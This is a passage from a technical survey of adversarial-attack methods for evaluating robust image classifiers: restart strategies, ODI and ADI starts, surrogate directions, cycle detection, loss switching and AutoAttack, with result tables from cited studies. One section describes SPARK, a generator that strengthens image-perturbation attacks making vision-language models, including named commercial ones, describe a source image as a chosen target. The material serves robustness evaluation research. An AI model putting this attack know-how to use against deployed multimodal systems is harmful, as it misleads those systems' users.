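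Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested 47 defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With only four restarts of 25 steps each, ODI was stronger than PGD on every defence. On the 12 CIFAR-100 networks, accuracy was 0.43 to 1.43 points lower under ODI than under PGD. The strongest network tested had 66.75% robust accuracy under PGD, 66.06% under ODI and 65.88% under AutoAttack. On four CIFAR-10 defences, the differences were far larger.

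| Defence | PGD (25×4) | ODI (25×4) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.62% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 56.04% | 43.15% | 34.22% |
| Manifold regularization | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% |

ODI exposed much of the false robustness, but it left accuracy 6 to 18 points above its level under AutoAttack. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave ODI ten initial steps and five restarts of 30 steps, and accuracy on the same four defences fell to 38.68%, 42.52%, 37.95% and 9.99%. So ODI's settings matter on defences like these, although Tashiro and colleagues found that they made almost no difference on an ordinary adversarially trained network.

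*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) offers an explanation for several of these cases. The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one that raises the best wrong class and one that lowers the true class. If one part is much larger, it determines the direction of every step, even when following the other would cause an error. ODI's random weights rescale the parts and break this pattern, but only during ODI's two steps, after which the imbalance can return. The paper's attack follows one part at a time for its first 20 steps. With 100 steps in total, it lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 6.4 points more than ODI did on each of 17 defences, although its larger steps may explain some of the gap.

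The same paper shows that uniform restarts do little against this problem. PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps left 70.70% accuracy on adversarial interpolation, 64.10% on feature scattering and 56.00% on sensible adversarial training. ODI with five restarts of 100 steps used an eightieth of the compute and left 50.85%, 44.89% and 46.32%, respectively. The PGD figures come from 1,000 images, so they could be off by about three points, much less than any of the gaps.

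In that study, ODI was worse than PGD on three of the 17 defences. The gap was clearest on a network with standard adversarial training, which kept 45.32% accuracy under PGD and 47.23% under ODI. A margin-loss attack without ODI did even worse on that network, leaving 51.49%. If the ODI runs also used the margin loss, PGD's advantage there may have come from its loss function rather than its starting points.

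*Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that ODI helped more on CIFAR-10 than on its other datasets. The gain for ordinary PGD is 1.2 points in the paper's table but 1.8 in its text, and both figures are in line with the other studies.

To see which directions lead to success, Liu and colleagues ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defences and recorded w for every run that found an error. On most networks, the successful vectors had a negative average weight on the true class and a positive one on the class that the model wrongly predicted. On feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, both weights were positive on average. On manifold regularization, the usual signs were reversed, so runs that first pushed towards the true class tended to succeed. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking. A rule that discards every w with a positive weight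 on the true class would remove the best directions on such a defence.

They then used the opposites of the successful directions in place of random ones after the first restart. On seven ordinary defences, this raised measured accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.37 points, probably because the first random restart had already broken most of the vulnerable images and PGD could recover from many bad starts. On the four defences in the table above, it raised accuracy by 2.2 to 14.8 points. Bad directions therefore weaken the attack most on the defences where ODI is most useful, which motivates the adaptive directions covered in the next section.

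There are few direct tests of ODI on the networks that led the rankings after 2022. Some later attacks are designed to get the same diversity without restarts. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) describes an attack that mixes each new gradient with the previous search direction, so its path covers more of the ball. Five restarts of 100 steps and a single run of 500 steps succeeded on almost the same number of images, which suggests the variety came from the path rather than the random starts.

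Yamamura, Oe and colleagues extended this attack in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) and tested it on 30 networks from RobustBench. They define output diversity as how much the leading wrong class changes during a run. With the margin loss, their attack lowered accuracy on all ten ImageNet networks by 0.46 to 0.96 points more than AutoAttack's version of PGD did. This supports the idea behind ODI on much newer models, including transformers, but they did not compare their attack with ODI. It is unclear how much ODI would add to an attack that already switches between wrong classes.

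## Starting points taken from earlier attacks, other models or trained generators

ODI draws its directions at random and so wastes many restarts. An attacker can choose better starting points by using earlier successes on the same model, gradients seen during a run, a similar model or a network trained to produce starting points. A good starting point raises p, the chance that one run succeeds, but a bad one can lower p below its value for a random start, making the affected inputs look robust.

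### Directions that worked on other images

Successful ODI directions lean a particular way on each defence, and Liu and colleagues built that lean into later draws. They call the method adaptive direction initialization (ADI). The first restart is ordinary ODI. The attack stores the vector w for every image that this restart breaks, in a set W, and then computes one sign for each class c:

κ_c = sign( sum of w_c over all w in W )

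From the second restart on, it builds w for each surviving image from three kinds of weight:

- The true class gets a random weight between −0.5 and 0.1 if its κ is negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive.
- One wrong class, picked at random, gets −0.8 or 0.8, with the sign of its κ.
- Every other class gets a random weight between −1 and 1, as in ODI.

The weight on the true class therefore has the learned sign in five out of six draws. On a defence such as manifold regularization, where pushing towards the true class tended to work, ADI also pushes that way.

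Read literally, the formula sums weights by class number across images with different labels. On CIFAR-10, each class is the true one for only a tenth of the images, so the bias in the true class's weights would mostly disappear from the sum. In the statistics that motivated the method, Liu and colleagues give the true class its own column and rank the wrong classes by their logits, and an implementation should probably do the same.

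ADI needs no more gradient evaluations than ODI. Liu and colleagues compared the two with the same budget, five restarts of 30 steps and ten initial steps each.

| Defence | ODI | ADI | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 55.11% | 54.96% | 54.92% |
| HYDRA, a pruned network | 57.36% | 57.26% | 57.14% |
| Feature scattering | 38.68% | 38.29% | 36.62% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 42.52% | 40.01% | 36.45% |
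| Sensible adversarial training | 37.95% | 37.19% | 34.22% |
| Manifold regularization | 9.99% | 7.75% | 1.35% |

On seven ordinary defences, including the first two in the table, ADI lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, or 10 to 18 images in 10,000. On the last four defences, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 points, but accuracy was still 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than under AutoAttack.

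Another experiment, with five restarts of 100 steps, helps separate the benefit of ADI's learned signs from that of moving the logits at all. On three ordinary defences, adding ADI to PGD with uniform starts lowered accuracy by 0.42 to 1.04 points, but adding it to an attack that already used ODI lowered accuracy by only 0.04 to 0.15 points. Most of the benefit on such defences comes from spreading the starts across the logits, which ODI's random directions already do.

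Wrongly learned signs can make ADI less successful than ODI, as the three-class example from the previous section shows. The attack can reach only class 2, and half of all ODI directions succeed. If W comes from similar images, the learned signs are negative for classes 0 and 1 and positive for class 2, and about 94% of ADI's directions succeed. If most images in W were instead broken by reaching class 1, the signs for classes 1 and 2 are reversed and only about 14% succeed. A 95% chance of breaking the input then takes 20 restarts, compared with 5 for ODI.

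This could happen in practice because W contains only the easy images, which a single run broke, while the attack applies the signs to images that survived. ADI limits the damage by keeping most of the weights random. Alternating ADI with plain ODI restarts would limit it further.

### Reusing the best point so far

An attack can also reuse points instead of directions. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes an entry that did this on a large scale. The contest supplied 5,000 particle physics records, each with 87 numbers, and a network that sorted them into two classes. Entrants had to flip the network's answers with the smallest possible changes, measured in the ℓ1 norm, with no fixed limit on the size of a change. The score was the share of flipped answers multiplied by e^(−20D), where D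 is the average size of a successful change.

Each run first increases the network's error and, once the prediction changes, shrinks the perturbation. The attack makes 20 runs of 2,750 steps in parallel and repeats this for 150 rounds.

| Runs in each round | Starting point |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original record |
| 1 | The best changed record found so far |
| 8 | Random points on the line between the original and the best so far |
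| 10 | Random points on the line between the original and a random record of the other kind |

After a round, the attack has a 50% chance of choosing new starting points by these rules. Otherwise it continues from where the runs stopped.

A single run of 50,000 steps scored 0.934, one round of 20 runs (55,000 steps in total) scored 0.956, and all 150 rounds (8.25 million steps) scored 0.9756. Variety among the runs is a likelier cause of the gain from the single run to the first round than reuse of earlier rounds, since the first round had none to reuse. But Stefanopoulos and Voskou varied the step sizes as well as the starting points, so the effect of the starting points alone is unknown. They credit the mixtures with records of the other kind for success on the hardest cases, where local gradients were a poor guide.

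Reusing earlier results suits the search for the smallest successful perturbation because a known success shows where a smaller one may lie. FAB starts its later runs closer to the image for the same reason. In an evaluation with a fixed ball, one success is enough for each input, so only the ends of failed runs are left to reuse. In the V-shaped example, a failed run ends at δ = 1. Every point between there and the clean image has δ > 0, so a run started from any of them climbs back to δ = 1 and fails again, whereas uniform starts succeed half the time.

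Keeping some uniform starts limits the possible loss. If a share λ of the R runs starts uniformly, the chance of success is at least

1 − (1 − p)^(λR)

even when every informed run fails. Here p is the success probability of a uniform start. At worst, then, the evaluator needs 1/λ times as many restarts. With half the runs reserved for uniform starts, an input with p = 0.01 takes at most 598 restarts instead of 299 for a 95% chance.

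### Varying the path instead of the start

Yamamura and colleagues look for variety within a single run. PGD follows the current gradient, while their conjugate gradient attack adds a multiple of the previous search direction:

sₖ = gₖ + βₖ sₖ₋₁

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + η · sign(sₖ) )

Here gₖ is the gradient of the surrogate loss and βₖ is a number that depends on how the gradient has changed since the last step. In ACG, the earlier version of the attack, βₖ usually stayed below 10 but sometimes reached about 500. When βₖ is that large, the old direction outweighs the new gradient, and the attack almost repeats its last step.

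The revised attack, ReACG, recalculates βₖ from gradients scaled to length 1 whenever βₖ grows too large. It also keeps its first, largest step size for longer. In a 100-step run, ReACG can first halve the step size at step 43, compared with step 22 in ACG. As a result, successive points lie further apart, and on more images the leading wrong class changes during the run.

Yamamura and colleagues ran ACG, ReACG and AutoAttack's version of PGD once each, for 100 steps from the clean image. With the margin loss, ReACG was the strongest on 25 of 30 networks. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points more than PGD. Most of the gain over PGD came from the conjugate direction, since ReACG's revisions to ACG lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.34 points.

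AutoAttack's PGD was stronger than ReACG, by up to 0.9 points, on all three versions of a defence that combines two networks. ReACG broke some images that PGD missed, so there is reason to combine the two attacks. In longer runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ACG overtook ReACG from 400 steps onward. On ImageNet, ReACG stayed ahead up to 1,000 steps.

Restarts can still help when an attack follows a more varied path. When Yamamura and colleagues repeated both attacks from uniform starts, accuracy fell as the number of restarts grew. Their experiment does not show whether one longer run with the same compute would have lowered accuracy further, and the earlier conjugate gradient study found almost no difference.

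### Directions computed on another model

The methods so far need the target's gradients. An attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs can instead compute gradients on a surrogate model, a different network that the attacker controls, and try the resulting directions on the target. Tashiro and colleagues do this using gradients of the weighted sum of logits from ODI, and call the general method output-diversified sampling (ODS). Here ODS supplies a new direction at every step of the search, not only a starting point. Efficiency is measured by the number of queries, or images submitted to the target.

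They added ODS to two existing attacks. SimBA uses the target's scores. It picks a direction, tries a step along it and then one the opposite way, and keeps the first that raises the loss. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Ordinary SimBA draws its directions from a fixed set of wave patterns, and the ordinary Boundary Attack draws them from Gaussian noise. The ODS versions calculate them on one of four surrogate networks, chosen at random at each step. They tested the attacks on 300 ImageNet images against an undefended ResNet-50.

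| Attack | Measure | Ordinary directions | ODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, any wrong class | Average queries | 909 | 242 |
| SimBA, chosen wrong class | Average queries | 7,114 | 3,503 |
| Boundary Attack, any wrong class | Median ℓ2 change after 10,000 queries | 4.30 | 0.57 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen wrong class | Median ℓ2 change after 10,000 queries | 27.05 | 3.76 |

These comparisons count the same kind of query, but the ordinary versions have less information because they use no surrogate. The query counts also leave out the training of the surrogates. P-RGF is a fairer comparison because it also uses a surrogate to help estimate the target's gradient. With one surrogate each, P-RGF needed 211 queries on average under the ℓ2 norm, and the same kind of gradient estimation with ODS needed 133. Without a surrogate, this kind of estimation needed 633.

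The surrogate has to be a trained network, because random networks produced no extra variety in the target's logits. But its training data can differ from the target's. Tashiro and colleagues trained five small networks on 100 ImageNet classes that were not in the test. The Boundary Attack then reached a median change of 0.98, worse than the 0.57 with well-matched surrogates but far better than the 4.30 with Gaussian noise.

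An attack that needs fewer queries on average can still fail on more images. When the attacks had to reach a chosen class with an ℓ2 change of at most 5, SimBA with ODS averaged 2,843 queries and succeeded on 90.3% of the 300 images. The Square Attack, a random search without surrogates, averaged 11,647 queries and succeeded on 96.7%. An evaluator who chose the attack with fewer queries would have counted about 19 more images as surviving. Gradient estimation with the same surrogates succeeded on 99.0%, so the surrogates were probably not the main cause of SimBA's lower success rate.

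### First directions for attacks that see only labels

Many label-only attacks start with a direction from the original image. They search along it for the distance at which the label changes, then adjust the direction to shorten that distance. The first direction is usually random noise, the direction towards another image, or an equal increase in every pixel value. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a first direction from the original image itself, without queries, a surrogate model or training.

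They separate the image into brightness and two colour channels and cut each channel into small square blocks. A discrete cosine transform writes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to fine. For each pattern, they measure the variance of its strength across the image's blocks, draw Gaussian noise with that variance, and transform the noise back into pixels. They keep only the sign of each resulting change as the direction.

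The noise forms patches of the same sign, so the effects of neighbouring values cancel less than in ordinary pixel noise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the direction agrees with the sign of the gradient on average if the patterns that vary most in the image are close enough to those the model is most sensitive to. Independent random signs have an average agreement of zero. An attacker who sees only labels cannot check whether the patterns are close enough.

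Along the constructed direction, a ResNet-50's label changed at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 on a 0–1 scale, or about 20/255. Uniform noise, the best of the five usual starts, needed 0.315, about four times as far. The comparison is fair because constructing the direction takes no queries, although the full attack uses some to choose the block size.

The study found networks far more sensitive to changes in brightness than in colour, but its explanation for this is less well supported than the finding itself. On the ResNet-50, the correlation between the image's variation and the model's sensitivity was only 0.03 for brightness, compared with 0.91 and 0.96 for the colour channels. On an adversarially trained network, it was 0.70 for brightness and negative for both colour channels.

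Liu, Zhang and colleagues guard against a poor guess by testing a second direction, made from random coloured squares, and starting from whichever is closer to the decision boundary. The random squares were slightly better on adversarially trained networks. The distances they report are only for the starting points, and an attack with gradients would normally cover the same distance in a few steps, so these results are weak evidence for replacing uniform starts in PGD.

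### Trained generators

With a trained generator, most of the computation happens before the attack begins. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator called SPARK for attacking vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The attacker wants the model to describe a source image as if it were a target image. Since the attacker cannot see inside the model, the usual method perturbs the source image until several publicly available image encoders represent it much like the target. This takes hundreds of gradient steps, normally from a random start.

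SPARK is a network with 9.8 million parameters. It receives the source image, the encoders' representation of the target and the current perturbation, and returns an update. Beginning from uniform noise, it runs four times:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + G(source, target, tanh(hₖ), k)

δₖ₊₁ = ε · tanh(hₖ₊₁)

G is the network, h is an unrestricted version of the perturbation, and δ is the perturbation. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, δ stays inside the ℓ∞ ball. Shahgir and colleagues trained the network on 50,400 image pairs, then continued from its last output with an ordinary gradient attack.

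They tested three such attacks with 300 steps and ε = 16/255. A language model judged whether each victim's caption for the perturbed image matched its caption for the target. The table shows the success rate, averaged over six open models.

| Gradient attack | Random start | SPARK start | Random start, unseen image classes | SPARK start, unseen image classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAttack-v2 | 50.5% | 65.8% | 49.7% | 64.5% |
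| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% | 44.7% | 57.8% |
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% | 58.8% | 66.6% |

With 600 steps, PRAFAttack reached 66.8% from a random start and 70.2% from SPARK, so a longer run recovered about half of the difference. In a stronger version of PRAFAttack with five encoders, SPARK raised the average success rate on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon from 48.8% to 53.2%, although SPARK was trained with only three encoders.

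Producing a start with SPARK takes 0.37 trillion arithmetic operations, against 57 trillion for 300 steps of PRAFAttack, so attacks from SPARK and random starts use nearly the same compute if training is not counted. Training SPARK took as much compute as 230,000 such attacks, enough for 230 random starts per pair on a test set of 1,000 image pairs. These experiments compare one SPARK start with one random start, so they do not show how SPARK would compare with 230. Random restarts would also be less useful here than in ordinary PGD, because the attacker cannot learn from the encoders which run has fooled the victim. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that SPARK saves as much compute as its training used after about 22,000 images with the five-encoder attack, where 100 steps from SPARK do about as well as 300 from a random start.

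A generator can also fail when ε changes. Perturbations from the 16/255 version, rescaled or clipped to 8/255, succeeded on at most 5.3% of pairs without further gradient steps. A version trained at 8/255 reached 22.1% and raised PRAFAttack's success rate from 22.5% to 25.4%. An evaluator who tests several values of ε may therefore need a generator for each. A larger generator, with 39.1 million parameters, matched the encoders more closely but fooled the victim models less often (50.8% against 53.4%), which suggests that it had learned peculiarities of the encoders.

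For a defended classifier, the same risk would be that these starts keep missing some basins of attraction that uniform starts would sometimes reach. Searches over text have no ball to sample from, so they must start from a text, and the choice of text matters.

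## Dividing a fixed amount of compute between restarts and steps

A good starting point makes each run more likely to succeed, but the evaluator still has to decide how many runs to make and how long each one should be. Both choices draw on the same compute. If the attack drops every input as soon as it breaks, the number of gradient evaluations for a whole test set is roughly

surviving inputs × steps × restarts

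If 5,000 of 10,000 images survive the attack and each run has 100 steps, the surviving images take 0.5 million gradient evaluations for 1 restart, 5 million for 10 and 50 million for 100.

Inputs that break add little to the total number of gradient evaluations. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Philip Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 against a network that Carmon and colleagues had trained with additional unlabelled images. At 1,000 steps each, the 6,201 surviving images account for 6.20 million gradient evaluations, and the measured total was 6.21 million. The 2,768 images that broke needed about five steps each.

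With many restarts, the formula slightly underestimates the number of runs, because an input that breaks on the 50th run has already used 49 full ones. In the invented test set of 1,000 inputs, 100 restarts take about 54,900 runs, 2% more than the formula predicts.

### Why robust models are expensive to test

An undefended model takes almost no compute to break. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD fooled an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255 after a median of three steps. When an image survives, the attack runs every step of every restart on it, so the compute needed rises with the model's robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues counted the backward passes that AutoAttack made on each of 47 defences. It made 12.9 million on the strongest CIFAR-10 network, which had 65.88% robust accuracy, and 2.3 million on the network trained with manifold regularization, which had 1.35%.

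Dropping broken inputs saves compute only if the code checks the label after each step. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD in three widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) makes no such check and runs all its steps on every image. On Carmon and colleagues' network, that would increase a 1,000-step run from 6.2 to about 9.0 million gradient evaluations, even if the evaluator first removed the images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The check adds almost no compute, so there is rarely a reason to leave it out. The main exception is the Good–Turing estimate, which requires all the runs on every input.

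### An example with 1,000 gradient evaluations per input

Suppose an evaluator can use up to 1,000 gradient evaluations on each surviving input. On one vulnerable input, the chance that a run succeeds depends on the run's length. The table shows invented chances and the totals calculated from them with the restart formula.

| K×R | Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that at least one run succeeds |
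|---|---|---|
| 1000×1 | 10% | 10% |
| 100×10 | 4% | 34% |
| 20×50 | 0.5% | 22% |

With 1,000 gradient evaluations, an attack can make one 1,000-step run, ten 100-step runs or fifty 20-step runs. The 1,000-step run has a 10% chance of success. Each 100-step run has only a 4% chance, but ten of them have a 34% chance of at least one success. Fifty 20-step runs, with a 0.5% chance each, reach 22%. When the chance p that one run succeeds is small, the chance that at least one of R runs succeeds is close to p × R. The best run length K is then the one with the most success per gradient evaluation, p/K, which is 0.01% for 1,000 steps, 0.04% for 100 and 0.025% for 20.

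The best length varies from one input to another, and some images break only after thousands of steps. If p is zero at 100 steps, no number of 100-step restarts will help. Imagine a test set with 100 inputs like the one in the table and 40 others on which a 1,000-step run succeeds 60% of the time and a 100-step run never does. With 2,000 gradient evaluations per input, the expected number of broken inputs is:

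| Use of 2,000 gradient evaluations | First kind, out of 100 | Second kind, out of 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of 1,000 steps | 19 | 34 | 53 |
| Twenty runs of 100 steps | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| One run of 1,000 steps and ten of 100 | 40 | 24 | 64 |

An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of input is more common is therefore better off with a mixture of run lengths.

### Measured results on one network

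Three groups have attacked Carmon and colleagues' network at ε = 8/255 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which allows a comparison with real data. Doldo and colleagues ran the long PGD attacks, and Croce and Hein ran the attacks with five restarts. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran the 100-step attacks from the clean image, including one that changes its loss twice. All the other attacks use cross-entropy, and every PGD attack has a fixed step size of ε/4.

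| Attack | K×R | Gradient evaluations per surviving image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100×1 | 100 | 62.09% |
| PGD | 500×1 | 500 | 62.02% |
| PGD | 1000×1 | 1,000 | 62.01% |
| PGD | 100×5 | 500 | 61.86% |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD | 100×1 | 100 | 61.74% |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD | 100×5 | 500 | 61.47% |
| PGD with three losses in turn | 100×1 | 100 | 59.97% |

Making the single run ten times as long broke only eight more images. At 500 gradient evaluations, five runs of 100 steps broke 16 more images than one run of 500, so restarts were a slightly better use of compute. However, the groups used their own code, and 16 images is not much larger than the variation between random seeds on similar networks. Changing losses broke 212 more images than PGD with cross-entropy alone with the same compute, which is far more than that variation.

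These figures fit a rule of thumb from Gowal and colleagues, who advise tuning the optimizer, the surrogate loss and the step size with one restart, then adding as many restarts as the available compute allows. They offer it only as a suggestion, say that the best balance between steps and restarts is unclear when compute is limited, and don't test the rule against an alternative. The support for it is indirect. When they varied the number of steps and restarts of their MultiTargeted attack on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the attack's strength levelled off as either number increased. On the MNIST challenge model, tuning lowered accuracy by 0.59 points without extra compute, while using 360 times as much compute lowered it by only a further 0.82.

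Croce and Hein's results show why tuning should come first. They ran PGD on 43 networks with cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and 5 restarts, using three fixed step sizes.

| Defence | Step size ε/10 | Step size ε/4 | Step size 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data (Carmon and colleagues) | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% |
| CIFAR-10 model (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
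| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.16% | 58.24% | 51.29% |

A step of 2ε crosses the whole perturbation ball, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient lands on an edge of its range. Each step then jumps to another corner of the ball, and a single run can try up to 100 corners. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search. It is a crude substitute for restarts on the last three defences, whose gradients mislead ordinary PGD, but it weakens the attack on the first two, where a finer search works better. Even on the last three, it left accuracy at least 17 points higher than AutoAttack did.

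The settings that work best for a single restart may not be best for twenty. ODI, for example, can do worse than uniform starts on the first restart but better after several. In the invented example, an evaluator who chose the run length by comparing single runs would pick 1,000 steps, the worst of the three options. Gowal and colleagues do not list the number of steps among the settings to tune with a single restart. Comparing several K×R settings with the same product is a fairer way to choose it.

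### Stopping a run that has entered a cycle

Doldo and colleagues found a way to identify many of the steps in an attack that cannot change its outcome. In PGD with a fixed step size and the sign update, the next point depends only on the current one, so a run that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat the same points forever. The attack has already checked all of them, so it can stop without missing an error that further steps would have found.

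The sign update makes the attack likely to return to an earlier point, because it moves each pixel value by a fixed amount or not at all. Suppose the loss is highest when one value has changed by +3, and the step size is 2. At +2 the gradient is positive, so the value moves to +4, where the gradient is negative and the next step returns it to +2. If the updates keep every other value at the edge of its range, the whole image alternates between two points. Doldo and colleagues observed cycles only on the boundary of the ball. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

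Their modified attack keeps a short fingerprint of every point it has visited and ends the run when a fingerprint recurs. They compared it with ordinary PGD on 12 defended networks from RobustBench. Both attacks started from the clean image, used a step size of ε/4, ran for at most 1,000 steps, and checked for success after every step. They gave identical robust accuracy on all 12 networks but often took very different numbers of steps. The table shows six of the networks.

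| Network | Dataset | Robust accuracy, both attacks | Steps in millions, PGD | Steps in millions, with cycle detection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 29.11 | 2.68 | 91% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.56 | 16.07 | 42% |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 5.97 | 0.22 | 96% |
| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 6.21 | 3.37 | 46% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 4.83 | 0.18 | 96% |
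| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 4.53 | 4.45 | 2% |

The saving was about 90% or more on eight of the 12 networks. It was less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks, because most of their surviving images never entered a cycle within 1,000 steps, and keeping the fingerprints made the attack up to 2% slower on those two. The saving is smaller with shorter runs, but it was still between 20% and 60% on several networks with a limit of 100 steps.

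Cycle detection matters most for large models. PGD on ConvNeXt-L takes 29 million gradient evaluations, equivalent to about 23 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and cycle detection cuts this to about two passes. On ImageNet, the resulting accuracy was within one point of RobustBench's figure for all but one network. It was within three points on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100. A fast PGD run is therefore a useful first check but cannot replace a stronger attack.

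Cycle detection works only when the next point depends on the current one alone. It doesn't work with momentum, Adam, a shrinking step size or a randomized model, so using it means giving up several improvements that make PGD stronger.

An evaluator can also use the saved steps for restarts. Doldo and colleagues gave each image 500 steps and jumped to a new random start whenever a run entered a cycle. On the four CIFAR networks where runs entered a cycle after 35 to 44 steps on average, this allows about 11 to 14 runs per image. The extra runs lowered accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 points but took 11 to 14 times as many steps as stopping at the first cycle. On Carmon and colleagues' network, where cycles start much later, accuracy fell by 0.10 points. On the two networks that rarely cycled, accuracy was 0.01 and 0.03 points higher with the jumps, which is possible only if the two attacks had different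 first runs.

Another conclusion in the same paper, that plain PGD is often stronger than AutoAttack's version of it (APGD), doesn't hold up. Doldo and colleagues measured 69.35% robust accuracy for Carmon and colleagues' network under APGD with cross-entropy and 500 steps per image, against 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein, who developed APGD, had measured 61.47% for the same network with the same loss and number of steps. Their PGD result, 61.86%, agrees with that of Doldo and colleagues, so only the APGD results differ, by about eight points. For three more networks in Doldo and colleagues' comparison, robust accuracy is about 11 points higher under APGD than under PGD, possibly because of the same problem. In Croce and Hein's own test with cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 networks. The savings from cycle detection don't depend on this comparison.

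### Changing the loss during one run

The three-loss attack on Carmon and colleagues' network was more effective in one run than PGD was in five. Antoniou and colleagues divide the steps into equal stages and change the surrogate loss at the start of each. Each stage starts from the point where the previous one ended, so they describe the method as a more elaborate form of initialization.

The one-input V-shaped example shows how this can help. Cross-entropy takes both wrong classes into account, and the logit of class 2, the only one the attack can reach, has the steeper slope. The gradient of cross-entropy therefore points towards the error from every start below δ = 0.55, while that of the margin loss does so only from starts below 0. A uniformly random start succeeds 77% of the time with cross-entropy and 50% of the time with the margin loss. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching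 to the margin loss keeps the 77% rate. The opposite order loses it, because a run that has climbed to δ = 1 under the margin loss stays there under cross-entropy. Switching to the margin loss later in the run also helps because cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one.

Antoniou and colleagues used cross-entropy first, then the margin loss, then the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss for AutoAttack. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits does not change the loss. Each run had 100 steps and began at the clean image. The combination was stronger than the best single loss on all 25 networks tested, lowering robust accuracy by a further 1.1 points on average on 15 CIFAR-10 networks, 0.9 on six CIFAR-100 networks and 2.1 on four ImageNet networks.

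The gain comes from combining different losses, not from switching itself. Alternating between the closely related margin and DLR losses changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points in either direction. Adding a third loss to cross-entropy and the margin or DLR loss did not always help, probably because each stage then has only a third of the steps.

They then repeated the attack with a step size that shrinks from 2ε to zero, from one start and from five. The table compares the results with Croce and Hein's AutoAttack figures for five CIFAR-10 networks.

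| Network | Best single loss, 100×1 | Three losses, 100×1 | Three losses, shrinking steps, 100×1 | Three losses, shrinking steps, 100×5 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (ResNet-50) | 52.24% | 50.27% | 49.87% | 49.68% | 49.25% |
| Unlabelled data (Carmon and colleagues) | 60.86% | 59.97% | 59.72% | 59.67% | 59.53% |
| Pre-training | 56.61% | 55.35% | 55.20% | 55.13% | 54.92% |
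| YOPO | 46.28% | 45.32% | 45.17% | 45.00% | 44.83% |
| TRADES | 54.21% | 53.41% | 53.26% | 53.19% | 53.08% |

The alternating losses and the shrinking steps added no compute and together lowered accuracy by about 1 to 2.4 points. Going from one start to five took five times the compute and lowered accuracy by 0.05 to 0.19 points. Across all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the extra starts lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points on average. Differences this small are close to the noise. On three networks in the same study, the rival attack GAMA-PGD left accuracy slightly higher with five starts than with one, so those figures must come from separate sets of runs.

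### How AutoAttack spends its compute

AutoAttack also moved from restarts towards more varied runs. Its three gradient attacks originally had five restarts each, and the introduction to Croce and Hein's paper still describes that version. The standard version has no repeated random restarts.

| Attack in the standard version | Runs | Compute per surviving image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps | 100 gradient evaluations |
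| APGD with the DLR loss, aimed at one wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 900 gradient evaluations |
| FAB, aimed at one wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | About 900 gradient evaluations |
| Square Attack, a random search | One run | 5,000 forward passes |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, but on ImageNet they are only 9 of 999, so the number of gradient evaluations doesn't grow with the number of classes. Targeting a fixed number of classes is essential for FAB, whose untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step. On CIFAR-10, five restarts of 100 steps would take the untargeted version about 5,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 900 for the targeted version.

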